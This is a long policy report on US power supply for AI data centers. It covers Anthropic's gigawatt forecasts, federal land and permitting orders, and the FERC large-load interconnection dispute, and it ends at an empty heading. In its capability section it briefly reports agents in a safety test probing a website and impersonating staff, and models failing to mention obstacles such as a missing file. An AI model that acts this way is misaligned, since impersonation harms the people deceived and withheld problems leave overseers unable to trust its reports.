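With emergency powers, Washington could probably supply enough electricity for a very large training run, and chips would be scarcer than power. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a national project that uses the Defense Production Act to take over electricity from plants near existing data center projects. Expanding the planned site in Abilene or one in Homer City to 7.4 GW would take only about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's.

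Ordinary permitting reform can do less because it does not produce equipment. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that waits for transformers have risen from 24–30 months to four or five years, so a developer ordering one now would get it in 2030 or 2031. Nearly half of the 12 GW of American data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, mainly for lack of such hardware. Anthropic proposed loans and stockpiles to address the shortage, but factories also take time to build.

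Developers may also find the power without federal help. Ostrovsky thinks American supply will probably keep up, because electricity costs little compared with chips and a company that can afford the chips will pay whatever the power costs. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center into service in 122 days. But researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby parts of Memphis after the turbines arrived. Federal action could make such projects cleaner and cheaper, and perhaps faster, but that is a more modest claim than Anthropic's warning that companies might have to leave or postpone research.

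### AI against Anthropic's four criteria

AI had met part of Anthropic's definition of powerful AI by early December 2026. The most demanding criterion is intellectual ability at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and AI has reached that level in mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central problems of the field.

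Computer science is not far behind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a serious weakness that two years of expert review had missed in a proposed American standard for digital signatures. There is much less evidence for biology and engineering, where an idea has to work in a laboratory or a factory before it counts as a discovery, so the claim about "most disciplines" is unproven.

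Anthropic's second requirement was that the AI could use every interface open to a person at a computer. Models can now operate a browser well enough to cause trouble. Epoch AI says that in October 2026, agents in another company's safety test probed its website and impersonated its staff. Models are less dependable at interpreting images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy, and the five best answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try. The average was 86 percent when models had to answer correctly every time, including on close variants of a question. Misread images caused most of the mistakes.

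Models can also work alone for hours or days. The attack on the signature standard took Mythos Preview about 60 hours. But Anthropic specified that powerful AI would ask for clarification when needed, as a highly capable employee would. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) acknowledges that in two tests its newest models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. When Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own office in November, none met the standard it sets for employees.

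The remaining criterion was control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running Google's robotics models picked and packed car parts on a Mercedes-Benz production line with 96 percent success. General-purpose models are worse at controlling robots. The best one Artificial Analysis tested in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated episodes.

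AI would therefore have to improve a good deal in the next few months for the more confident forecast in Anthropic's web post, "late 2026 or early 2027", to come true. The letter's forecast, "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", could still be right. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that this level of intelligence "may be close at hand" and that it expected transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. Both statements allow for an arrival in 2027, but neither repeats the earlier date.

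### The data centers against Anthropic's gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center in the world at the end of November 2026, with 1,246 megawatts for its computers. Cooling and other equipment would bring the whole site to about 1,700 megawatts. These numbers are approximate. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, and cautioned that one estimate in five is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

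| Anthropic's forecast | Late November 2026 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW for one training run by 2027 (March 2025) | Largest site: about 1.7 GW | Largest site in 2027: about 2.1 GW |
| 2 GW for one run in 2027 (July 2025) | Largest site: about 1.7 GW | Possible if one run takes over the largest site |
| 5 GW for one run in 2028 (July 2025) | Largest site: about 1.7 GW | Largest site in 2028: about 2.7 to 3.2 GW |
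| At least 50 GW for US AI by 2028 (July 2025) | Roughly 23 to 45 GW | Likely |

The site figures include cooling, estimated using Epoch AI's standard allowances. They make Anthropic's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because companies rarely devote a whole data center to one training run. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with other companies, including Anthropic. New Carlisle, the largest site built for Anthropic, should pass 2 GW in 2028, a year later than Anthropic anticipated.

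The March forecast of a 5 GW run by 2027 was much too high. The July forecast of 2 GW in 2027 was far better, but the forecast of 5 GW in 2028 is hard to judge. The power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, computers at a single site would draw 2 GW by the summer of 2027 and 5 GW about a year later, almost exactly as Anthropic expected. But the biggest project under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, is due to have less than 2.5 GW when it is complete in 2028. A developer that wants 5 GW that year will almost certainly have to connect several sites.

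The national total is harder to establish, because nobody meters AI data centers separately. Epoch AI covers 99 sites, most of them American, with a capacity of 20.4 GW including cooling. In September it covered 86 sites, which had an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing. If the 99 sites have a similar share of the power, AI data centers worldwide have about 46 GW. If half to three-quarters of that is in the United States, the national total is 23 to 35 GW.

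An estimate based on chip sales is higher. Epoch AI added up the rated power of every AI chip sold by the major manufacturers, plus an allowance for other equipment, and estimated about 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025. Demand has been roughly doubling every year, so the total should now be near 60 GW, with 30 to 45 GW of it in the United States. Both methods measure what the sites could draw at full capacity. Average use is typically 60 to 80 percent of that.

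Even the lower estimate is several times the 5 GW that EPRI and Epoch AI gave for American AI in 2025. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference, so the 2025 figure was probably too low or covered fewer chips. American AI was therefore closer to 50 GW than that year's forecasts implied.

The country would have to add about 13 GW a year to reach 50 GW by the end of 2028 if it starts from 23 GW, but only 5 GW in total if it starts from 45 GW. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centers could demand 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. That would put them at around 50 GW in late 2028, even with growth well below the recent rate. If the lower estimate is right, widespread delays like those of 2026 could still push that date back. The March target of 50 additional gigawatts by the end of 2027 looks out of reach on all but the highest estimates.

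Much of the future capacity is under contract. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing and to set up its own data centers, according to its securities filing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). By June, it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). OpenAI's Stargate program had only 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 but should pass 9 GW by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A signed lease does not guarantee that a site will open on time, but these companies clearly still expect to need the power.

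Anthropic's July estimate of 50 GW in total is the most accurate of the three forecasts, its March estimate of 5 GW for one training run is the least accurate, and the forecast of powerful AI falls in between. This ranking weakens the part of the argument about training. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October, when no data center had much more than 1 GW of computers. If AI can get that far without a 5 GW cluster, the first powerful AI may not need one either, and officials who leased federal land for such clusters would be counting on later models to need them. The accuracy of the 50 GW estimate supports Anthropic's broader request for power plants and transmission lines, which would be worth considering whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2035.

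## Which requests appear in the federal measures of 2025?

Federal measures in 2025 offered land for data centers and shorter environmental reviews, as AI companies had asked. None set a national gigawatt target or used the Defense Production Act to get developers turbines and transformers sooner. Several of the adopted ideas predate the companies' 2025 submissions, because President Biden put them into an executive order during his last week in office.

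### The White House meeting of September 2024

Biden administration officials met executives from AI companies, data center operators and utilities on September 12, 2024, to discuss how to power AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended. The administration then created a task force on AI data centers.

Later that month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had given officials a document arguing for data centers of 5 GW each in several states. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the power company Constellation, had heard that Altman wanted five to seven of them. That would be 25 to 35 GW for one company, at least as much as Anthropic later estimated all the leading American developers would need for training. Officials had thus seen the 5 GW figure almost six months before Anthropic used it in its letter to OSTP.

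### Biden's order on federal sites

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025. He told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease for "frontier AI data centers", and the Bureau of Land Management to look for land where developers could build clean power plants to supply the data centers.

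The order did not specify a size for these data centers. A site counted as "frontier" if a developer could use it to produce, in a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched the best available at the time. The largest training runs in 2025 drew 100 to 150 megawatts, so a site far smaller than OpenAI's 5 gigawatts could have qualified.

Biden attached conditions that the companies had not asked for. Where the departments judged it lawful and in the public interest, developers on federal land would have to:

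- secure enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour
- pay all the costs, including environmental reviews, transmission lines and a market rent
- meet security standards for protecting equipment and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help assess the risks of their models
- plan to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms
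- buy some advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to do so

The hourly rule was demanding because developers could not offset electricity used at night by buying extra solar power at noon. They would need batteries or a source that runs around the clock. New reactors would come too late, since Biden wanted sites where nuclear plants could serve AI by the end of 2035.

### Could the sites have opened by the end of 2027?

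Biden wanted the leases to set a target of full operation by December 31, 2027, which left little time given the order's other deadlines.

| Step | Deadline | Months left before the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify federal sites | February 28, 2025 | 34 |
| Invite proposals | March 31, 2025 | 33 |
| Announce winners | June 30, 2025 | 30 |
| Finish permits | End of 2025 | 24 |
| Start construction | January 1, 2026 | 24 |

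The 24 months allowed for construction were realistic. Anthropic later estimated that a frontier data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, which would leave at most six months to spare.

Environmental reviews under NEPA often take years, but agencies would have had six months after choosing the winners to complete one for each site, consult tribes and wildlife officials, and process wetlands permits. To save time, Biden asked the Defense Department for a programmatic review of data centers by the close of bidding, around the end of April, which gave the department about 15 weeks. Anthropic later asked for a programmatic review too.

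Equipment was an even bigger problem. The wait for American-made transformers was three years. To receive them by the end of 2027, a developer would have had to order them by the end of 2024, two weeks before Biden signed the executive order. A developer that waited until it had won a site would have received them in mid-2028.

New transmission lines take more than ten years on average, so only short lines or spare capacity on existing ones could have helped. The order therefore favored sites near lines with spare capacity. It also softened most of its deadlines with phrases such as "if possible", and all of them fell after Biden left office.

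### The Energy Department's 16 sites

President Trump left Biden's order in force for six months, and the Energy Department continued much of the program. On April 3, 2025, the department's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) announced possible locations, about five weeks after Biden's deadline for finding them. They included national laboratories, nuclear weapons facilities and two former uranium enrichment plants.

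In its request for information, the Department of Energy aimed for construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, almost exactly Biden's dates. The department also defined "AI infrastructure" in similar words and suggested that developers might have to pay for grid upgrades, which Biden had wanted to require. But it presented the program as following Trump's order of January 23 and did not mention Biden's order in the main text.

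In a March letter, Anthropic asked OSTP to explore using federal property. It also set its power target for 2027. Both the idea and the date were already in Biden's order, so the letter cannot have been their source. At most, it encouraged the new administration to keep them.

OpenAI had direct access to the Energy Department before the department published its request for information. According to Data Center Frontier's *U.S. Advances AI Data Center Push with RFI for Infrastructure*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright traveled to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in February with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Oak Ridge was on the department's list of sites in April. But in May OpenAI still would not commit to using public land, even though it already had a research partnership with Los Alamos, another site on the list.

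### What happened on the sites

On July 24, 2025, the department chose four sites for further development, but progress since then has been slow. The sites are Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the Paducah enrichment plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

- **Savannah River:** The department's nuclear security agency chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease in phases, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The planned data center would have 2 GW of its own generation.
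- **Paducah:** The department selected the investment firm Brookfield the same month for a $100 billion complex with a new gas and battery plant, as *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026) reports. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) predicts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.
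- **Portsmouth, Ohio:** The department announced a similar project in March 2026 at this former enrichment plant, which was among the original 16 sites but not the four. Like Paducah, it is still undergoing decontamination.
- **Oak Ridge:** The department promoted two locations there in October 2025. By August 2026 it was not accepting the proposals it had solicited and had turned to Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

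By the summer of 2026, the department had chosen developers and begun negotiating, but it had not announced a working data center. Savannah River and Paducah could no longer meet the 2027 target, because 18 months of construction would have lasted until January 2028 even if it had started on the day the department picked a developer.

The program also differs from Anthropic's proposal, which called for sites in the western states, where developers could use nearby federal land for solar and geothermal plants. Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River are all in the eastern half of the country, and Paducah is to run on gas. An investment firm and a contractor, not frontier labs, won the right to develop Paducah and Savannah River, although a lab could still rent space from them.

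Anthropic had also argued that federal land would let developers avoid local zoning. That advantage grew as opposition to data centers spread. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a summary of a press report, lists overcoming local opposition among the administration's aims.

### The AI Action Plan's infrastructure chapter

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Its introduction presents AI as a race for global dominance and sums up the energy policy in a slogan, "Build, Baby, Build!"

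The infrastructure chapter is more detailed about permits than about power. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the text, contains these main recommendations for data centers and their power plants:

- create new categorical exclusions from NEPA
- extend FAST-41, a process in which a federal council coordinates agencies and publishes a permit timetable, to all eligible data center and related energy projects
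- explore a nationwide wetlands permit for data centers
- loosen or simplify rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other environmental laws
- have agencies with large landholdings identify sites for data centers and power plants

The wetlands recommendation is unusually specific. It calls for any such permit the government adopts to cover sites large enough for a modern AI data center and to let developers build without first notifying the Army Corps of Engineers.

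The chapter opens by contrasting China's rapid growth with American energy capacity, which it says has "stagnated since the 1970s". Its recommendations for the grid are vaguer, and include keeping old power plants open, getting more electricity through existing power lines, and giving priority to "dispatchable" plants, which operators can turn up or down as needed. The plan mentions growing the grid but sets no goal for new transmission and names no federal authority for approving it.

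### Trump's July order

Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on the same day. The Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) shows how he turned parts of the plan into instructions to agencies. The order applies to "Qualifying Projects", and a project can qualify in any of four ways:

- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand
- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
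- it protects national security
- a cabinet secretary from one of four departments designates it

The order covers a data center only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. That also meets the first test, so every data center the order covers qualifies automatically. The $500 million threshold mainly matters for other projects, such as power lines, gas pipelines and factories that make transformers.

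The order's 100-megawatt threshold is one-fiftieth of the 5 GW that Anthropic expected a frontier training run to need, so the order covers many ordinary inference data centers as well as the few giant training sites. It supports a wide expansion of the industry and gives frontier projects no special treatment.

Trump gave agencies ten days to list existing NEPA exclusions that could help these projects, and told the White House's environmental council to work with them on new ones. He also told agencies to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to trigger NEPA. A $2 billion project with a $900 million federal loan would qualify for that presumption, though it could still need a review for another reason, such as being on federal land.

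The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) also promotes loans, grants and tax incentives, which the order directed the commerce secretary to organize.

The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment among the components it covers, and also includes other "dispatchable baseload" sources. It does not name solar panels or wind turbines. Anthropic had asked the government to let developers choose their energy sources.

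Trump revoked Biden's entire order in a single sentence. This ended its clean power and labor conditions, but also several provisions that AI companies wanted. Biden had ordered a programmatic NEPA review of data centers. Anthropic had published its request for one only two days before the revocation, and OpenAI had asked for programmatic reviews in May. Trump's replacement order provides for a programmatic study only of effects on endangered species. He also removed the requirement for AI Safety Institute agreements, although Anthropic's March letter had asked for more government testing of AI models.

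The administration continued to work on permits after July. Bloomberg Government's *White House Rolls Out New Action Plan to Speed AI Development* (2025) reports that on September 15 the White House announced further steps on environmental reviews and officials met companies including Oracle and several data center operators.

### Tracing the requests

The table compares the main requests with Biden's order, the Action Plan and Trump's July order. The "Who else had asked" column includes earlier government proposals, because a request cannot have caused a measure that already existed.

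| Request | Company | Matching provision | What was changed | Who else had asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land for data centers and power plants | Anthropic, March and July 2025 | Biden's order, the Action Plan and the July order | Trump dropped Biden's conditions; the three sites with announced projects are in the East, not the West | Biden had ordered it in January; IFP found it among the main themes of the OSTP comments |
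| NEPA exclusions | OpenAI, March, May and October 2025; Anthropic, July 2025 | Biden's order, the Action Plan and the July order | Trump extended them beyond federal sites; no national security waiver | Biden, in January |
| Programmatic NEPA review of data centers | OpenAI, May 2025; Anthropic, July 2025 | Biden's order only | Trump revoked it | Biden, in January |
| Nationwide wetlands permit | Meta, March 2025; Anthropic, July 2025 | Biden's order, the Action Plan and the July order | The July order requires only a study of whether to create one | Biden, in January; Microsoft complained about wetlands permits in May |
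| Faster transmission approvals | Anthropic and OpenAI, March 2025 | Biden's order; in part, the July order | Lines can qualify for faster federal permits, but states keep their role | Google and Amazon |
| National gigawatt target | Anthropic, 50 GW by 2027; OpenAI, 100 GW a year | None | – | None of the other companies compared earlier, as far as is known |
| Priority orders for equipment under the Defense Production Act | OpenAI, October 2025 | None | – | IFP found support for using the act to speed up energy permits |

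Biden's order contained a version of the first five requests, and he signed it before OSTP asked for comments. The March submissions could therefore at most have influenced Trump's decisions to keep, change or revive those policies. The companies might still have influenced Biden's order. Altman and Amodei met his officials four months before he signed it, and OpenAI published its infrastructure blueprint in November 2024. But officials also heard from utilities and think tanks, and IFP had published a similar program in October.

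Anthropic's *Build AI in America* resembles Biden's order especially closely. Like the order, it paired Defense and Energy Department sites with Bureau of Land Management land for power. It also repeated his proposals to reuse old environmental studies, combine reviews for geothermal plants and have the government buy scarce grid equipment. The main text does not mention his order. Anthropic may have been trying to save parts of an existing program by presenting them without Biden's name or most of his conditions, but it could also have got the ideas from the same experts.

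The companies got part of what they asked for on NEPA. OpenAI had requested exclusions that included a national security waiver, and Anthropic had requested national security exemptions that would allow faster reviews. Trump's order directs agencies to create exclusions only for work that normally has no significant effect on the environment. Protecting national security can qualify a project for help under the order, but it does not exempt the project from review.

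The July order does even less for transmission. Biden had told the Energy Department to use all its suitable powers to build or finance lines for federal sites, including through the Western Area Power Administration. This is close to the use of Section 1222 that Anthropic proposed six months later. He had also told the department to consider declaring national corridors around the sites, which Anthropic and OpenAI both supported. The July order mentions neither instruction. It can speed up federal permits for a line, but state approval is often the slowest part.

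Neither president adopted a gigawatt target for AI, and the closest measures were targets for particular energy sources. Biden told the Interior Department to set a target for geothermal capacity, without specifying its size or date. Anthropic noted that Trump had signed an order aiming for 300 GW of new nuclear power by 2050. That is six times the 50 GW Anthropic had suggested for AI by 2027, but the deadline is 23 years later and the power is for all users, not only AI.

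### Priority orders for turbines and transformers

OpenAI's request for priority orders could not have appeared in the July measures, because Lehane sent it to OSTP three months later. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government put some orders ahead of others, and Title III lets it pay to expand production through purchases, loans and similar support.

A Title I order changes who gets a turbine first, but not how many turbines exist. If a factory makes 50 turbines a year and already has orders for 200, a new customer would wait four years. A priority order could put that customer at the front, and everyone else would wait longer. They might include utilities building power plants for homes or for another company's data center.

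Anthropic proposed Title I only for grid connections. For equipment, it suggested building government reserves by guaranteeing purchases of transformers, turbines and circuit breakers whenever prices fell below a set level. It also proposed loan guarantees, because manufacturers were afraid to build new factories in case AI's demand for power faded. Unlike a priority order, guaranteed purchases would protect manufacturers from that risk and could increase supply.

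Biden's order had included a similar plan. The Energy Department would consider buying transformers to give manufacturers more certain demand, and later selling them when market conditions were right. Trump revoked the whole order. Under his July order, a large transformer or turbine factory can instead qualify for faster permits and perhaps financial support.

The Action Plan mentions the Defense Production Act once, in a chapter on manufacturing technologies such as drones and robots, where it lists Title III of the Act as one of several ways to pay for developing them. It does not propose using the Act for power equipment.

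### Searching the texts for AGI

None of the three main texts contains the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", or gives a date by which human-level AI might arrive. The same is true of the main text of the Energy Department's request for information.

| Text | AGI or superintelligence | Arrival date for AI | Gigawatt target for AI | Deadline for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
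| Biden's order, January 2025 | No | No | No | Full operation by the end of 2027 |
| Energy Department request, April 2025 | No | No | No | Operation by the end of 2027 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Trump's July order | No | No | No | No |

Biden's order uses the word "gigawatt" only in a criterion for choosing land for power plants. It directed the Bureau of Land Management to favor sites near transmission lines with at least 1 GW of spare capacity.

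Biden's order also uses the phrase "powerful AI" in its everyday sense. Biden wanted better security at laboratories that develop such systems, and warned that adversaries might gain access to "powerful future systems". He also ordered work on the risks of capabilities that future frontier models "may possess". These passages are closer to Anthropic's argument than anything in Trump's July order, but they contain no forecast of Nobel-level AI.

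The Action Plan expects AI to bring about "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance", but gives no date. In a chapter on testing models, it warns that the most powerful systems may create new security risks "in the near future". It describes slow adoption, rather than a shortage of models, as the main obstacle to getting the full benefit of AI. This view fits an argument for more inference better than one for a 5 GW training run.

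Only the 2027 deadline in these texts might reflect an AGI timeline, because it falls at the end of the period in which Anthropic thought powerful AI could arrive. But Biden said this was the time frame needed to stay ahead of competitors. If he had expected powerful AI in 2027, a data center that reached full capacity on the last day of that year would have been too late to train it. Trump's July order removed the deadline without setting a new one.

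### Did the plan reflect Anthropic's filing?

Many of the plan's recommendations resemble Anthropic's March filing, as Anthropic said, though its energy requests are not the best examples. In its statement on the day of the plan's release, the company named four closely aligned proposals, which concerned obstacles to the government's own use of AI, regulations that impede innovation, federal purchasing, and adoption by the military. It also praised the plan's support for AI safety research and government testing of models.

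On energy, Anthropic applauded the administration's commitment to faster permits for data centers and power plants. The March letter had made six main requests on the subject, and the plan clearly adopts two of them:

- **Faster permits:** in the plan.
- **Use of federal property:** in the plan.
- **Faster transmission approvals:** not specifically; the plan concentrates on existing routes.
- **Work with states on their permitting:** not in the infrastructure chapter.
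- **Existing federal money for energy projects:** not in the infrastructure chapter, though Trump's July order asks agencies to find some.
- **A target of 50 additional gigawatts by 2027:** not in the plan.

In its statement, Anthropic objected to the lack of transparency rules for AI developers and to the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, but not to the missing target. It repeated its warning that a lack of power might force companies to move abroad, but left out the number of gigawatts and the date that had made its March request distinctive, writing only that powerful AI would arrive "in the coming years".

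The two energy requests that the plan adopted are poor evidence of Anthropic's influence, because Biden had ordered both before the company wrote its letter and other respondents wanted them too. The plan's most specific permitting idea, the nationwide wetlands permit, suggests Meta's influence, since Meta had asked for one four months before Anthropic. But Biden had told the Army Corps in January, before Meta's request, to create new nationwide permits for AI data centers where appropriate.

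## What happened to the request for faster grid connections?

AI companies got part of what they wanted. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting data centers, but did not impose the single national rule that OpenAI had welcomed. The operators proposed new rules in November 2026, and FERC had not ruled on them by early December.

### Why a gigawatt is hard to connect

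Before a utility can supply a new data center, engineers have to check whether the existing lines and substations could carry the extra load, even if a line or a power plant failed. If not, someone has to build more. New transmission lines take far longer to build than data centers, so a site that needs one could be finished years before it gets full power.

A gigawatt is also a large addition for a local utility. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a forecast by the utility AES Ohio of more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. That implies a current peak of a little over 3 GW, so a one-gigawatt site would raise it by almost a third. PJM expected peak demand across its region to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW of that.

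Utilities don't know how much of this demand is real. Some of the projects waiting for a connection are "phantoms" that nobody will build. ComEd, which serves northern Illinois, told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had forecast a year earlier. If a utility builds for every request, other customers may end up paying for unused lines, but waiting for certainty delays the real projects.

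### Who regulates the connection?

The Federal Power Act limits FERC to regulating interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and leaves retail sales, local distribution and power plants to the states. A data center is a retail customer, but a very large one may connect directly to the transmission system, so both FERC and the states can claim authority over the connection. FERC has had standard rules for connecting power plants of more than 20 megawatts since 2003, but it had always let the states regulate how customers connect.

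Both sides can quote *New York v. FERC*, a 2002 Supreme Court case. The court wrote that FERC's authority over interstate transmission doesn't depend on whether the electricity goes to a reseller or directly to a consumer. But it also let FERC decline to regulate transmission that utilities bundle with the power they sell to retail customers, partly because the jurisdictional questions were so complicated. The court did not decide whether FERC can set the terms for connecting a retail customer.

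### The Energy Secretary's proposal

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to begin a rulemaking on connecting large loads to the grid. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025) invokes a law that lets the secretary propose a rule to FERC and set a reasonable deadline for a decision. FERC has to consider the proposal but does not have to adopt it. Wright wanted final action by April 30, 2026, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025) calls an extraordinarily short timeline for a FERC rule.

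Wright's proposal had 14 principles. These mattered most to AI companies:

- The rule would cover new loads of more than 20 megawatts that connect directly to transmission lines.
- Loads that agreed to be "curtailable", so that the grid operator could cut their supply when necessary, would get faster studies, possibly within 60 days.
- Large loads would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades that the studies assigned to them, perhaps with credits later.
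- Developers would pay deposits, show that their projects were ready and face penalties for withdrawing, which would discourage phantom projects.
- Engineers would study a data center and a power plant at the same site together. A 500-megawatt data center with a 600-megawatt plant could ask for the right to send 100 megawatts to the grid and to take nothing from it.

The rule would not have applied in Texas, where OpenAI has its flagship site in Abilene.

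Lehane welcomed the proposal in his letter to OSTP four days later, so that letter cannot have prompted it. But the idea of connecting flexible data centers sooner was already in Anthropic's July report and OpenAI's September paper, and either could have encouraged Wright to include it.

### What the companies told FERC

*Big tech, states and utilities weigh in on DOE data center plan* (Camacho, 2025) reports that more than 160 parties sent comments. Latitude Media's *What's in FERC's large load interconnection docket* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google agreed that slow connections threatened American leadership in AI. They and the other large companies disagreed about how much FERC should do about it.

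OpenAI wanted the most federal intervention. It proposed a "national interest" designation for loads above 250 megawatts, which would require transmission providers to connect them through a fast track. It also wanted flexible loads to go ahead of inflexible ones. That threshold would have admitted many ordinary data centers as well as the giant training sites. CSIS's *What’s at Stake in FERC’s Large Load Proposal?* notes that the data centers now reshaping the grid routinely exceed 200 to 300 megawatts.

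Google focused on data centers with a power plant nearby. If a 500-megawatt data center sits next to a 500-megawatt plant, the net flow to or from the grid is zero, and Google thought the study for such a pair should take no more than 90 days. It also supported making large users sign long contracts and pay minimum charges. Microsoft was willing to pay for upgrades in advance but wanted to be repaid over time, since other customers would also benefit from the lines.

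Meta opposed a detailed national rule, preferring guidance and, if appropriate, minimum standards. It wanted a threshold of 75 megawatts. It also objected to reserving faster connection studies for customers whose power can be curtailed, because many data centers can tolerate little downtime and regulations may restrict the use of their backup generators. Amazon thanked the Energy Department for starting a discussion that respected "jurisdictional boundaries".

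None of the companies is known to have argued from an AGI timeline in this proceeding. In its reply comments of December 5, OpenAI (2025) repeated its warning about the electron gap and argued that faster connections would help reindustrialize the country. It also predicted that the cost of AI would converge to the cost of energy. The comments did not mention AGI or China's goal of leading in AI by 2030. Published accounts of the companies' first comments report no AGI forecasts and don't mention a comment from Anthropic.

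FERC's legal test may explain the omission of AGI forecasts. The commission must decide whether the rates and terms of transmission service are just and reasonable, and whether they unduly favor some customers over others. A forecast of AGI has little bearing on either question. It could also hurt the case for a fast track, because a steelmaker waiting for a connection could ask why an AI company should go first on the basis of its own prediction.

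The closest thing to an argument from AI progress came from IFP, a think tank. In the spring of 2026, its *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* listed Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview among three developments that had strengthened the case for action. IFP did not need a forecast to make this point because the model already existed.

### The objections, and the replies

State regulators argued that the proposal was illegal. Their national association, NARUC, told FERC that the commission had never claimed authority over customers' connections because the Federal Power Act does not allow it, according to Utility Dive. States decide how to divide costs among households, businesses and factories, and NARUC thought that federal terms for one class of customer would upset that balance. Wright answered that he wanted FERC to regulate only direct connections to transmission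 lines, leaving retail sales and power plants to the states. In a post quoted in Energy Central's *DOE wants FERC to take over large data center grid connections*, Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG, a former state regulator, predicted that utilities would try to keep control of every connection by claiming that some part of it was local distribution.

Some states also said that their own processes worked. The Arkansas Public Service Commission warned that Wright's rule would disrupt them, according to New Project Media's *State regulators fire initial salvos against FERC rulemaking over large-load interconnection*. States had approved or were considering more than 60 special sets of rates and terms for large loads. By contrast, the R Street Institute argues in *Large Loads May Get New Grid Hookup Rules* that most utilities fail to plan in ways that would speed up connections. Even if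 that is true of most utilities, Arkansas could be right about its own system.

The state legislators' national conference asked who would be responsible for reliability if FERC controlled the connection of large loads to an already strained power supply. Faster connections don't generate electricity, and FERC has no authority to order new power plants. Wright's proposal dealt with only part of the reliability problem, by requiring reliability studies when an existing plant switches to serving a data center on the same site.

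Consumer advocates were divided. Their national association attacked an "unprecedented expansion" of federal power and called the April deadline unreasonable. It also warned that data centers could bypass their local utilities in states that don't let customers choose a supplier. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate and its allies asked FERC to make large loads pay the full cost of their upgrades, which would require FERC to have some role.

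OpenAI answered the complaint about costs by citing a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding that growing demand had tended to lower average retail prices in recent years, through 2024. On the same day, House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to FERC that residential prices had risen 13 percent since the start of 2025. Both claims can be correct because they cover different years. Neither shows how the much larger data centers planned for the late 2020s will affect prices.

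PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the region's markets for abuses, also objected to the promise of flexibility. It called voluntary curtailment by data centers "regulatory fiction" and wanted them to bring their own generation if they were to connect ahead of others. Studies cited by CSIS suggest that flexible connections can reduce stress on the grid if operators can enforce the cuts in power use. That is a fair reply to the monitor, but it depends on enforcement and not just a company's promise to reduce its load.

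### Six orders instead of one rule

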